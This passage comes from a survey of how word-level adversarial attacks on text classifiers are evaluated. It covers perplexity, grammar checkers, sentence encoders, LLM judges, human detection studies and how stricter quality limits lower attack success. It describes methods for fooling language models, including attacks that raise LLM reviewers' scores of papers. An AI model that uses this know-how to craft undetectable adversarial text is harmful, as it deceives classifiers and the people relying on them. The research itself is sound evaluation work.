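Missing these errors is a serious weakness in a checker for word-level attacks, because near neighbours in an embedding are often other forms of the same word. An attack that uses LanguageTool as a filter also lets through only the errors that LanguageTool misses. The output of TextFooler-Adj, including "world oil marketed", had to pass such a filter. Evaluating that output with the same program will show no increase in errors, by construction. The evaluation therefore needs a different checker from the one inside the attack. The same applies to perplexity when an attack has used it to reject candidates.

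An error count is still useful when it rises, because anyone can check why the program flagged a sentence such as "The films is slow." A count that doesn't rise is weak evidence of good grammar and no evidence of naturalness.

### Acceptability classifiers

Researchers train an acceptability classifier on sentences that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Unlike a grammar checker, it can learn patterns for which nobody has written a rule. However, it usually gives one score for the whole sentence and doesn't show which word is faulty. Averaging the scores across a text can also hide one very bad sentence among many good ones.

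The classifier can itself be attacked. Gao and Oates showed that a semicolon could change BERT's prediction. If one punctuation mark can mislead a classifier, its scores are doubtful for texts that an attack has selected because they mislead classifiers, especially if the scoring classifier and the victim model are versions of the same model.

Another approach compares two sentences directly. *Objective vs. Search* uses pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, and counts a language model as correct if it gives the acceptable one a higher average log-probability per token. This tests the language model rather than the text, so it can help a researcher choose a scorer. The comparison is harder to interpret for an original sentence and its altered version, because they may differ in word frequency and meaning as well as grammar. A lower probability therefore doesn't prove that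 the attack introduced a grammatical error.

A model that predicts text well may not be the best at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested 85 versions of one network, which differed in their tokenizers, on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They compared each version's bits per byte on the grammatical sentences with its accuracy on the pairs. The correlation was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.31. The versions had the same layers and training documents, so a wider range of models might show a stronger relation. Still, the result is a reason to test a scorer on grammar before using its perplexity to judge grammaticality.

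### Sentence similarity

A sentence encoder turns a sentence or passage into one vector. Attack papers report the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered text because a fluency score can't detect a change of meaning, such as the film review's "7/10" in place of "4/10". This similarity doesn't measure grammar, because even a text full of mistakes has a similarity of 1 to itself.

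Chiang and Lee tested how well this score detects bad replacements. They filled one to ten of the positions that TextFooler had changed in news items with words of a single type, such as right-sense synonyms, antonyms or random frequent words. They then used the Universal Sentence Encoder, the model in TextFooler's filter, to compare the 15 words around the latest replacement with the same stretch of the original.

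Even when random frequent words replaced the originals, the average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80. The attacks BERT-ATTACK and CLARE accept similarities of 0.7 or even lower, so most of these replacements would pass. TextFooler-Adj requires 0.98, which would exclude far more of them.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem because the scores rank the word types wrongly. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms with the wrong sense scored about as high as those with the right one. Other forms of the original word scored highest. "IBM to hires" means almost the same as "IBM to hire", so an encoder that responds to meaning can be expected to rate it highly. A stricter threshold therefore favours these forms, as it does with word similarity.

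Chiang and Lee repeated the test with four other encoders. Two trained on human ratings of sentence similarity separated antonyms from synonyms better on average, but the best general-purpose encoder in a popular software package still couldn't filter out the bad replacements. Comparing whole texts instead of 15-word stretches made the similarities even higher, because more of the words were identical.

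Some attacks compare each new version with the previous version instead of the original. BAE does this with a similarity threshold of 0.936, which allows an angle of up to about 20.6 degrees between the two texts' vectors. If three changes in a row each turned the vector by the full 20.6 degrees in the same direction, the angle to the original would reach about 62 degrees and the similarity would fall to 0.47, even though every change passed the threshold. A reported threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which two texts the attack compared.

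### Ratings by a language model

A newer method is to ask a large language model for a rating. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, used it to evaluate an attack that pushes a document up a search ranking by adding a passage and swapping synonyms. Their prompt defines a five-point scale:

| Score | Description in the prompt, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Very hard to read, almost incomprehensible |
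| 2 | Difficult to read, with errors that hinder understanding |
| 3 | Understandable but somewhat awkward |
| 4 | Mostly fluent, with minor errors that don't affect reading |
| 5 | Perfectly fluent and natural |

The prompt instructs the model to ignore content, meaning and whether the text is an adversarial attack, and to answer with a single whole number. These instructions are clear, but mentioning an attack could bias the model against the text. The scale also combines grammar, style and ease of understanding, so a score of 3 could mean an awkward phrase or a small grammatical error.

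GPT-4o-mini rated 32 texts from each attack. SentAttack averaged 3.77 and MCARA, an earlier attack, averaged 3.81, a difference of about one point on one of the 32 texts. MCARA also had slightly better perplexity, at 58.1 against 61.3, but two commercial grammar checkers together found fewer errors in SentAttack's texts, 127 against 138. With so few texts, these figures don't show which attack produces more fluent text.

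A document can also receive a high fluency rating and still be obviously strange. In one case study, the search query was about the president of a community college, but the attack added dictionary-style passages, such as an explanation of the verb "linger". Each sentence may be fluent, and the prompt instructs the model not to consider whether the passage belongs there.

### How well the ratings agree with people

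The most detailed recent comparison uses computer code instead of prose. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that rename variables and functions to mislead models that analyse code. GPT-4 rated the naturalness of the altered code from 1 to 5, and six experienced programmers rated the same code. The table shows how often GPT-4's ratings agreed with theirs.

| Attack | Same score | Within one point |
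|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 49% | 90% |
| Beam-Attack | 57% | 97% |
| WIR | 82% | 100% |
| MHM | 86% | 100% |

Agreement was highest for the crudest attacks, whose output GPT-4 nearly always gave the lowest score. When most scores are the same, raters often agree by chance. In one set of MHM's texts, GPT-4 gave a score of 1 to 87% and a score of 2 to most of the rest. Two raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would agree about 77% of the time. For ALERT, which chooses names to suit their context, chance agreement in the same task is about 43%. The observed agreement rates of 86% and 49% cover several tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that chance could account for much of the agreement in both cases. The ratings were least reliable for ALERT, the subtler attack, where researchers need them most.

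Mu and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's ratings of variable names, and its scores matched programmers' ratings far better than perplexity did. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the programmers' ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation for perplexity was −0.06, though a good measure of unnaturalness should have come close to −1. Variable names follow different conventions from English sentences, so these numbers may not carry over to altered prose.

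For prose, the closest evidence comes from texts that a model generated while researchers steered it toward or away from a topic. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the authors rated the fluency of 1,200 such texts from 0 to 2 without knowing which method produced each one. They compared their scores with a model's using kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, and judged the agreement sufficient for fluency. This supports using a model to spot badly broken text. But steering tends to damage text in different ways than replacing a few words does, and a three-point scale leaves little room for small differences.

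Studies of other kinds of rating give reasons for caution about using models to score fluency. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested models that judge whether an attacked chatbot's answer is harmful and found no consistent connection between individual models' scores and human ratings. Harmfulness is a different property from fluency, but the study shows that a model's judgments can become unreliable on the unusual texts that attacks produce. In one example from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a minimal change to a text raised a model's score from 9.3 to 10. A word-level attack might similarly raise the fluency score of the text it alters, by accident or by design.

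Ratings also need a baseline. When Mu and colleagues applied their smaller model to unaltered code, more than 60% of the samples scored 4 or less. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate the naturalness of answers from 0 to 100. Before any attack, one model's answers averaged 88.3 on a reading test but only 66.0 on mathematics problems. Someone who saw only the 66.0 might conclude that an attack had damaged the writing. An average of 3.77 out of 5 is also hard to interpret without the rating of the unaltered documents.

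Direct comparison avoids part of this problem. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) gives a model two texts and asks which is more fluent, with a tie allowed. Its prompt tells the model to ignore their order. For adversarial text, the natural pair is the original and its altered version. Running each pair in both orders would guard against order effects better than an instruction in the prompt. The result would be the share of altered texts that the model judges less fluent, which doesn't depend on how generously it scores on a five-point scale.

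### What a report of fluency should state

A useful report gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement and to judge how much a difference matters. For a word-level attack, that means:

- **The texts**: how many the researchers scored, how they selected them, how long they are, and how many words the attack changed in each.
- **The baseline**: every score for the originals as well as the altered texts, with the change calculated pair by pair.
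- **The spread**: the median change and the share of texts that became worse, since a few extreme perplexities can dominate a mean.
- **The scorer**: the exact model, tokenizer and formula for perplexity, and the name and version of any grammar checker or classifier.
- **Independence**: whether the attack used the same tool to choose its words.
- **The judge**: the model, the full prompt, the scale and the order of the texts, together with its agreement with people on a sample from the same attack, corrected for chance.
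- **Meaning**: a separate result, with a note of which texts the encoder compared.

Wei and colleagues meet several of these requirements. They print their prompt, name the judge and give the number of texts, but they describe the model used to compute perplexity only as "a language model".

A short report on a hypothetical attack might read: "We scored 500 altered reviews with a median length of 180 tokens and a median of six changed words. Perplexity under GPT-2 Large rose in 88% of them, by a median of 14%. A grammar checker that the attack had not used found a median of one new error per review. We ran each comparison in both orders. The judge preferred the original in 71% of pairs and agreed with human readers on 80 of the 100 pairs we checked." A reader could tell from this that the attack usually made the text worse and roughly how far to trust the judge.

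## What human readers notice

A program can score thousands of altered texts, but people have to judge whether a change is noticeable and whether the text still reads the same way. In the largest study of this, Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults. They also reviewed 15 earlier attack papers, of which three used no human judges and eight used two to six.

### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues used nine attacks from the TextAttack library against sentiment classifiers, on film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and service reviews from Yelp. Three of the attacks (BAE, BERT-ATTACK and CLARE) take their candidate words from a masked language model. Three (FGA, IGA and PSO) evolve a population of altered texts, and the rest (Kuleshov, PWWS and TextFooler) make the best available change at each step. None of the nine rounds a perturbed vector to the nearest word, so the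 results bear on rounding only indirectly, mainly through TextFooler's use of near neighbours.

The attacks produced 25,283 texts that misled the classifiers. Dyrmishi and colleagues selected 3,168 of these, each at most 50 words long, to cover different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words.

Each participant first read ten reviews one at a time, five altered and five original, and never saw two versions of the same review. They judged whether each review was positive or negative, whether it followed the rules of grammar, how clear its meaning was, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the suspicious words. Participants then read four more altered texts, were told how many words had been changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many. Finally, they saw the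 same four texts beside the originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors or lost the meaning.

Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of altered texts and 88.78% of original ones. Only this gap of about 17 points can be attributed to the attacks, because people evidently misread some unaltered short reviews or disagree with their labels. Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but also 21.43% of the originals.

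False alarms at that rate matter a lot when altered texts are rare. If attackers had altered 100 of 10,000 reviews, readers with these error rates would suspect about 60 of the altered reviews and about 2,120 of the genuine ones, so fewer than 3% of their suspicions would be correct.

When participants knew how many words had changed, they identified 52.38% of them. This is about twice what random picking would have found, since the attacks had changed roughly a quarter of the words in those texts. When participants didn't know the number, they identified 45.28% of the changed words, counting only texts they already suspected.

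Readers grew more suspicious and found the texts less clear as more words were changed, but agreement on the label did not depend on the number of changes. This is plausible for short reviews, where a single word can reverse the verdict and further changes mostly make the text odder. The selection also favoured heavily altered texts. More than a quarter of the answers in the first part concerned texts in the highest band, with up to 40% of the words changed, whereas TextFooler changed about 17% of the words in short film reviews when Jin and colleagues tested it on BERT. Readers would therefore probably suspect fewer than 60.3% of the texts that these attacks normally produce for such reviews.

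People who used English professionally identified 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native or bilingual speakers and 54.8% for people with limited proficiency. Native speakers reported added grammar errors most often. Proficiency did not affect the labels people chose.

### Fluent words that reverse the meaning

The nine attacks differ widely, and their ranking depends on the question asked. This table shows average ratings for clarity and preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best.

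| Attack | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered | Clarity | Meaning preserved | Said to add grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 | 16.4% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 | 48.0% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 | 34.5% |
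| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 | 50.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 | 43.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 | 47.0% |
| None (original text) | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | – | – |

Readers labelled 55.4% of the reviews altered by BAE and CLARE correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. For TextFooler, they labelled 85.9% correctly, which is not significantly different from the figure for unaltered reviews. Yet BAE and CLARE raised less suspicion than TextFooler and added far fewer grammar errors.

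This may be because a masked language model proposes words that are likely in a gap, and both "wonderful" and "dreadful" are likely in "The acting is ___". The attack then searches the candidates for one that changes the classifier's output, and a negative word is the surest way to change "positive" to "negative". "The acting is dreadful" is fluent, but the review is no longer positive.

TextFooler and FGA take candidates from counter-fitted embeddings, which tend to exclude opposites like "dreadful". The remaining words often fit the sentence badly but seldom reverse the opinion it expresses. BAE compares sentences for similarity, but Chiang and Lee found that antonyms pass such checks about as easily as synonyms. The source of the candidates doesn't explain every difference, since BAE and BERT-ATTACK both use a masked language model, yet BERT-ATTACK did better on labels and worse on grammar.

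*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), which introduced CLARE, also reported a large gain in fluency without a gain in validity. Judges compared CLARE with TextFooler on 300 news items. They preferred CLARE's fluency and grammar in 42.5% of cases and TextFooler's in 8.9%, with the rest neutral. But the labels they assigned matched the correct ones for 68.0% of CLARE's texts and 70.1% of TextFooler's, a difference within the margin of error.

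The instructions for linguists in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) include an example in which replacing "destroy" with "save" sounds more natural than replacing it with "knock" but reverses the meaning. The linguists therefore answered two questions about each pair of altered texts, one on meaning and one on how authentic the text sounded.

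An attacker who needs altered texts that both keep their label and pass as human writing has far fewer to use than one would expect from either survey figure alone. If the two judgments were independent, about 29% of altered texts would meet both conditions, compared with about 70% of the originals.

### Grammar and clarity

The survey's grammar results are puzzling. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants saw grammar errors in 38.9% of altered texts, and more often in texts they thought a human had written. Participants also noticed fewer errors as more words were changed, although LanguageTool detected more. BERT-ATTACK had the lowest error rate when participants saw only its altered texts, but the highest rate of added errors when they also saw the originals. The reverse was true of CLARE.

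If the analysis read the answers to the grammar question in reverse, that would explain all of this. The question was whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means the grammar is good. If the analysis counted "yes" as "has errors", then 38.9% is the share of altered texts that people found grammatical. People would then have suspected 44.6% of the texts they found grammatical and 73.0% of those they found ungrammatical, as expected. This is an inference from the printed questionnaire, but it fits the results better than the paper's conclusion that grammar errors don't make readers suspicious.

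The side-by-side comparison doesn't have this problem, because its question was directly about added errors. People reported added errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

Suspicion was strongly linked to how clear participants found a text's meaning. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The 25.5% is close to the false-alarm rate for original texts, so an altered text with a very clear meaning raises hardly more suspicion than an original.

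### When people choose the words

If automated attacks produce bad sentences because they choose words badly, people should do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this with 43 crowdworkers in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. The workers edited IMDB reviews to mislead RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that classified 93.8% of such reviews correctly. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and after each edit they saw how the classifier's prediction had changed. Colours marked the words that most affected the prediction.

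The workers succeeded on 86% of reviews when they could make any substitution, but on about 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did worse under the same restrictions.

Mozes and colleagues ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews. Other people then rated each text's sentiment and naturalness from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 raters per text. In the table, the sentiment column covers successful attacks, and the naturalness column covers only those that also kept the original sentiment. The error counts come from LanguageTool and cover all the texts.

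| Who or what chose the words | Attack success rate | Sentiment preserved | Drop in naturalness | Grammar errors per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11.2 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 15.0 |
| FGA | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 11.1 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 11.0 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 11.7 |

The crowdworkers' successful texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any automated attack, but they were clearly worse at preserving sentiment. Although the workers were instructed to preserve the meaning, 42% of their successful texts changed the sentiment. The workers were watching the classifier's score, and for them, as for BAE, changing the opinion was an easy way to move it.

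The unaltered reviews averaged 10.8 errors, and most attacks added less than one. BAE added about four and raised the count in 92.4% of reviews. In the review that Mozes and colleagues print, it replaced "dullest" with "liest", which looks like a fragment from a language model's vocabulary. Such fragments would raise the error count, but readers rated BAE's successful texts only slightly less natural, perhaps because one strange word in a long, informal review doesn't bother them much.

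Text length probably also explains why BAE preserved the sentiment in 82% of these reviews but only 55.4% of the texts in the larger survey. BAE changed 4% of the words here, and the opinion appears many times in a long review. In the same printed example, TextFooler turned "one of the dullest movies" into "one of the neatest movies", yet readers gave the full review the most negative rating possible. Averaging several raters can't account for much of the gap, because three independent judges who each had a 55.4% chance of choosing the right label would reach a correct majority only about 58% of the time.

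Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, examined the words the crowdworkers had chosen, using only texts that kept their sentiment. All the attacks tended to replace a word with a rarer one, such as "annoying" with "galling". The logarithm of word frequency fell by an average of 0.6 for people and 2.5 for TextFooler, so a typical human replacement was a little over half as common as the original word, and a typical TextFooler replacement about a twelfth as common.

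People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than TextFooler's or BAE's, as measured by counter-fitted embeddings. The average cosine distance was 0.47 for people, 0.57 for TextFooler and 0.69 for BAE, though FGA was slightly closer at 0.44. People also kept the share of sentiment words about the same. Of the words they replaced, 22.9% expressed sentiment, as did 20.7% of the words they put in. For BAE, the share dropped from 16.5% to 4.3%.

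These sensible choices make it more surprising that readers didn't find the human texts more natural. Replacing single words while leaving the rest of the sentence alone may be a hard way to write, whoever does it. Mozes and colleagues suggest that attacks on whole phrases might produce valid texts more reliably.

### How the design of a study changes the result

Papers that introduce an attack usually report better human ratings than independent studies do. Jin and colleagues used two judges per task to evaluate TextFooler. On 100 film-review sentences, the altered texts scored 4.01 out of 5 for grammar and the originals scored 4.22. The judges gave both versions the same label 92% of the time.

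The label result has held up fairly well for reviews (93% in the study by Mozes and colleagues and 85.9% in the larger survey), but it doesn't carry over to every task. In *AdvExpander* (2020), judges voted on whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. The majority was right for 85.0% of original pairs but only 71.5% of TextFooler's, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". On film reviews, the majority's accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 84.0%. By contrast, two biomedical experts in *BBAEG* (2021) labelled 88% and 84% of BAE's texts correctly on two datasets. Their task was to decide whether a text reported a harmful reaction to a drug, and a word that reverses an opinion may not change that answer.

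Readers can suspect a text that is grammatical, so the grammar score of 4.01 is consistent with their suspecting 61.5% of TextFooler's texts. "The lift was unsoiled", for example, deserves a high mark for grammar but may still make a reader suspicious. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports that volunteers gave the correct label to 77% of its altered news items and 84% of its altered sentence pairs, and concludes that most of the changes are imperceptible to humans. But correct labels don't show this, because someone can notice a change and still choose the right label. The same volunteers scored the altered news items 3.6 for fluency, against 4.1 for the originals.

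What readers notice also depends on what they are shown. In *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022), 60 volunteers saw the original text beside altered versions with the changes highlighted. This layout helps people compare meanings, but it can't test whether they would have noticed the changes unaided. For fluency, the volunteers chose the better of two altered texts, so the preferred text could still read badly. In *BAE* (2020), the three annotators first read 50 original texts to learn what normal ones looked like, which gave them a standard that an ordinary reader might lack. The paper acknowledges a gap between the scores of original and altered texts.

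Even the same answers can produce very different headlines. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, had crowdworkers rate film-review sentences from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). They used three word-level attacks and one that changes letters. The share of "suspicious" texts depends on which ratings count:

| Ratings counted as suspicious | Altered texts | Original texts |
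|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 17% |
| 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% |

Under the wider definition, 69% of all texts, altered and original together, count as suspicious. Tonni and colleagues note that this is closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. This similarity means little, because the 60.3% covers only altered texts, and the wider definition makes 61% of genuine texts suspicious. The gap between altered and original texts is 10 points under either definition, compared with 39 points in the earlier survey. The heavily altered texts in that survey probably account for part of the difference.

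The two studies also rank the attacks differently. Tonni and colleagues found BAE more suspicious than TextFooler, with averages of 2.68 and 2.24 on the five-point scale. TextFooler's average did not differ significantly from the 2.05 for original sentences. Dyrmishi and colleagues found TextFooler more suspicious than BAE, and Tonni and colleagues could not explain the disagreement.

Individual judgments are unreliable too. Tonni and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 315 sentences, and all three matched for only 43. Morris and colleagues showed ten judges a sentence, reprinted by Tonni and colleagues, in which a film is "restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", and three thought a human had written it. A study with one judge per text could easily have counted it as natural.

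Warning raters about altered text makes them more suspicious of original sentences too. In a smaller test, Tonni and colleagues told the raters that most of the sentences were altered, which was true. The average rating for original sentences rose to 2.42, the same as altered sentences had scored without the warning. The ranking of the attacks by average rating barely changed. It is therefore safer to compare results within one study than to compare percentages from two studies that gave raters different instructions.

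### Altered papers in peer review

In a more recent study, readers mostly missed the changes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, altered scientific papers to raise the scores that language models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B gave them. They tested whether 31 master's and PhD students with a background in the field could spot the changes. The students first saw a clean paper and an altered one, and were asked to say which was altered or that they couldn't tell. They then saw one altered paper and looked for the paragraph that contained the change.

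| Attack | Right paper chosen | Couldn't tell which paper | Right paragraph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 62% | 55% | 96% |

The students did no better than chance at picking the paper altered by BERT-ATTACK, and they rarely found the altered paragraph even when they knew there was one. When they compared two long papers, misspellings were about as hard to spot as TextFooler's changes, but almost every student found the misspellings when told to look.

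Length is the most likely reason these results are so much better for the attacker than those for short reviews. Lin and colleagues limited the search to the 50 most important words, and a paper has thousands, so readers see long stretches of unchanged text. But the first column is weak evidence. In each row, the first two percentages add up to more than 100, so the accuracy must exclude everyone who couldn't tell. If each student judged one pair per attack, the 50% for BERT-ATTACK is based on about nine answers.

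The students also weren't asked about meaning. In Lin and colleagues' example sentence, TextFooler replaced "model" with "paragon", which most readers would find odd. BERT-ATTACK changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". BERT-ATTACK's version reads well but makes the opposite claim about what the model discovers.

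## What stricter quality limits cost in attack success

An attack limited to readable text has fewer texts to choose from, so it misleads the victim model less often. The limits can reduce the success rate slightly or eliminate most of it, depending on which ones apply and how strict they are.

### Thresholds and weights

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, call the set of texts open to an attack its search space, S(x). It contains every version of the original text x that the attack can produce and that passes all its constraints. Many constraints compare a quality score q with a threshold τ, such as a word similarity of at least 0.9. Let A(x′) be the strength of the attack, for example 1 minus the probability that the victim model gives to the correct label. The attacker's problem is then

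maximize A(x′) subject to q₁(x, x′) ≥ τ₁, …, qₘ(x, x′) ≥ τₘ

The alternative is to add everything into one score, with a weight λ for each quality:

maximize A(x′) + λ₁q₁(x, x′) + … + λₘqₘ(x, x′)

A threshold rejects any text that falls below it, however good the text is otherwise, whereas a weighted sum lets a strong attack make up for poor grammar. The two methods can therefore pick different texts. Suppose three versions of a text have attack strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and quality scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With a quality threshold of 0.4, the attack picks the middle version. A weighted sum never does, because the first version scores highest when attack strength is weighted more than quality, and the third does when quality is weighted more.

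Weights are also harder to interpret than thresholds, because the effect of each weight depends on the others. *TransFool* (2023), an attack on translation models, has one weight for similarity to the original sentence and another for a language model's score. Raising the language model's weight made the similarity term relatively weaker, so the attack succeeded more often but its sentences were less similar to the originals.

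*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead maximizes quality, on condition that the label changes and the attack stays within a set number of queries to the victim model. Its quality score gives a weight of 0.50 to changing fewer words, 0.25 to sentence similarity and 0.25 to fluency, which is split between grammar errors (0.15) and perplexity (0.10).

### Why one success rate is a point on a curve

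Any text that passes a strict threshold also passes a looser one. If τ′ is stricter than τ, then

S(x; τ′) ⊆ S(x; τ)

Tightening a threshold can remove texts from the search space but never add any. If no allowed version of a text misleads the victim model under the loose limit, none does under the strict one. An attack that checked every allowed version could therefore not succeed more often under a stricter limit.

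A stricter quality limit generally lowers an attack's success rate because it leaves fewer versions of the text to choose from. But real attacks can't check every version. Yoo and colleagues count (T + 1)^W − 1 versions of a text with W words and T substitutes for each, or about 10³⁴ for 20 words and 50 substitutes. A search that examines only a few of them may occasionally do better under a stricter limit, if the limit happens to rule out substitutions that would have led to a dead end.

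A success rate therefore describes an attack at one setting of its limits. *TransFool* plots success against the permitted number of new grammar errors, and success falls as the limit tightens. *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* (2020) plots success against the number of candidate words. More candidates make the attack easier but may harm fluency and meaning, and the paper concludes that success rate "is not the most important".

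Xu and colleagues instead fixed the strength of the attack and measured the quality of the text. They tuned HotFlip to lower one classifier's accuracy on short restaurant reviews to 92.5%, 80.3% and 75.3%. As accuracy fell, the acceptability score of the text HotFlip produced worsened from −3.7 to −7.0 to −7.8.

### How existing attacks scored with people

The fullest study of how much stricter quality limits reduce attack success is by Morris and colleagues, who first measured how well two attacks met their own aims. The attacks were TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which was developed by Alzantot and colleagues and evolves a population of altered texts. Ten people judged each of 100 successful texts for every combination of attack and dataset.

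The judges saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as the minimum for a valid text. They avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. On a typical text, only about five of the ten judges chose the same answer, so individual ratings were noisy.

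In a separate test, people read a mix of original and altered sentences from MR, a film-review dataset. They called 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 18.6% of the originals computer-altered. These shares are close to those in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

LanguageTool found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. Seven kinds of error were at least ten times as common after the attack as before it. The counts below cover 3,115 texts.

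| Kind of error | Originals | Altered texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflected verb after a word like "can't" | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares" |
| Singular article before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Inflected verb after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| Pronoun directly before an "-ing" form | 3 | 112 | "we wanting" |
| Wrong verb form after a pronoun like "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does" |
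| Noun directly after a pronoun | 6 | 73 | "it game" |
| No verb after a pronoun and "can" | 4 | 46 | "we can appreciative it" |

Together, these errors rose from 67 to 1,054. All seven involve a clash between neighbouring words.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but used human judgments to help set stricter limits. They called the resulting attack TFAdjusted, and Chiang and Lee call it TextFooler-Adj.

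To set the word limit, the researchers showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9, from 0.5 in the TextFooler settings they examined. For vectors of length 1, a minimum cosine of c is equivalent to a maximum Euclidean distance of √(2 − 2c), so the change cut the permitted distance from 1 to about 0.45.

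They set the sentence limit by generating texts at thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and having people rate 100 texts at each. They chose 0.98, where the raters agreed on average that the meaning was intact. The third limit used LanguageTool to block any change that added an error the tool could detect.

| Texts | TextFooler's success | TFAdjusted's success | TextFooler's meaning rating | TFAdjusted's meaning rating |
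|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Success also fell from about 95% to 7% and 15% on two collections of sentence pairs, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from the other. The texts that remained were better. Their meaning ratings reached the standard of 4 on two of the three review collections and nearly reached it on Yelp. People asked to tell altered MR sentences from originals were right 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%; guessing would give 50%.

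One MR review mentions a film's "clever bits". TextFooler changed this to "clever smithereens" and TFAdjusted changed it to "clever traits", and both versions misled the classifier. This was TFAdjusted's only success among the ten randomly chosen attempts that Morris and colleagues printed, while TextFooler succeeded on nine.

TFAdjusted's output is rated higher partly because it uses better words and partly because the attack succeeds mainly on easier targets, where a small change is enough. It altered 11.1% of the words in MR sentences, compared with 18.9% for TextFooler.

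### Which limit cost the most

Morris and colleagues removed each limit in turn and reran the attack to find out which one caused the drop. The table shows the success rates.

| Limit removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

Most of the measured loss in attack success came from the limits on similarity. Removing the limit on word similarity raised the success rate on MR by 42 percentage points, while removing the grammar check raised it by one point on MR and by no more than two on any dataset.

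On IMDB the three gains add up to 105 points, more than the 71 points of attack success lost to the stricter limits, so they can't be read as each limit's share of the loss. One reason is that the same review can count toward more than one gain. If only the word limit blocks one misleading version of a review and only the sentence limit blocks another, removing either limit lets the attack succeed. The experiment also removed the word limit instead of restoring TextFooler's looser one, so the gain it measured is probably larger than the loss caused by raising the threshold to 0.9.

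The test added the grammar check to two strict similarity limits, which may already exclude many ungrammatical texts. The check's small effect therefore doesn't show that requiring good grammar by itself would reduce attack success only slightly.

### A rough correction for grammar

The original TextFooler results give some idea of what grammar would cost by itself. On MR, LanguageTool found new errors in 28.3% of the successful texts. If those no longer count as successes, the rate becomes

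86.6% × (1 − 0.283) ≈ 62%

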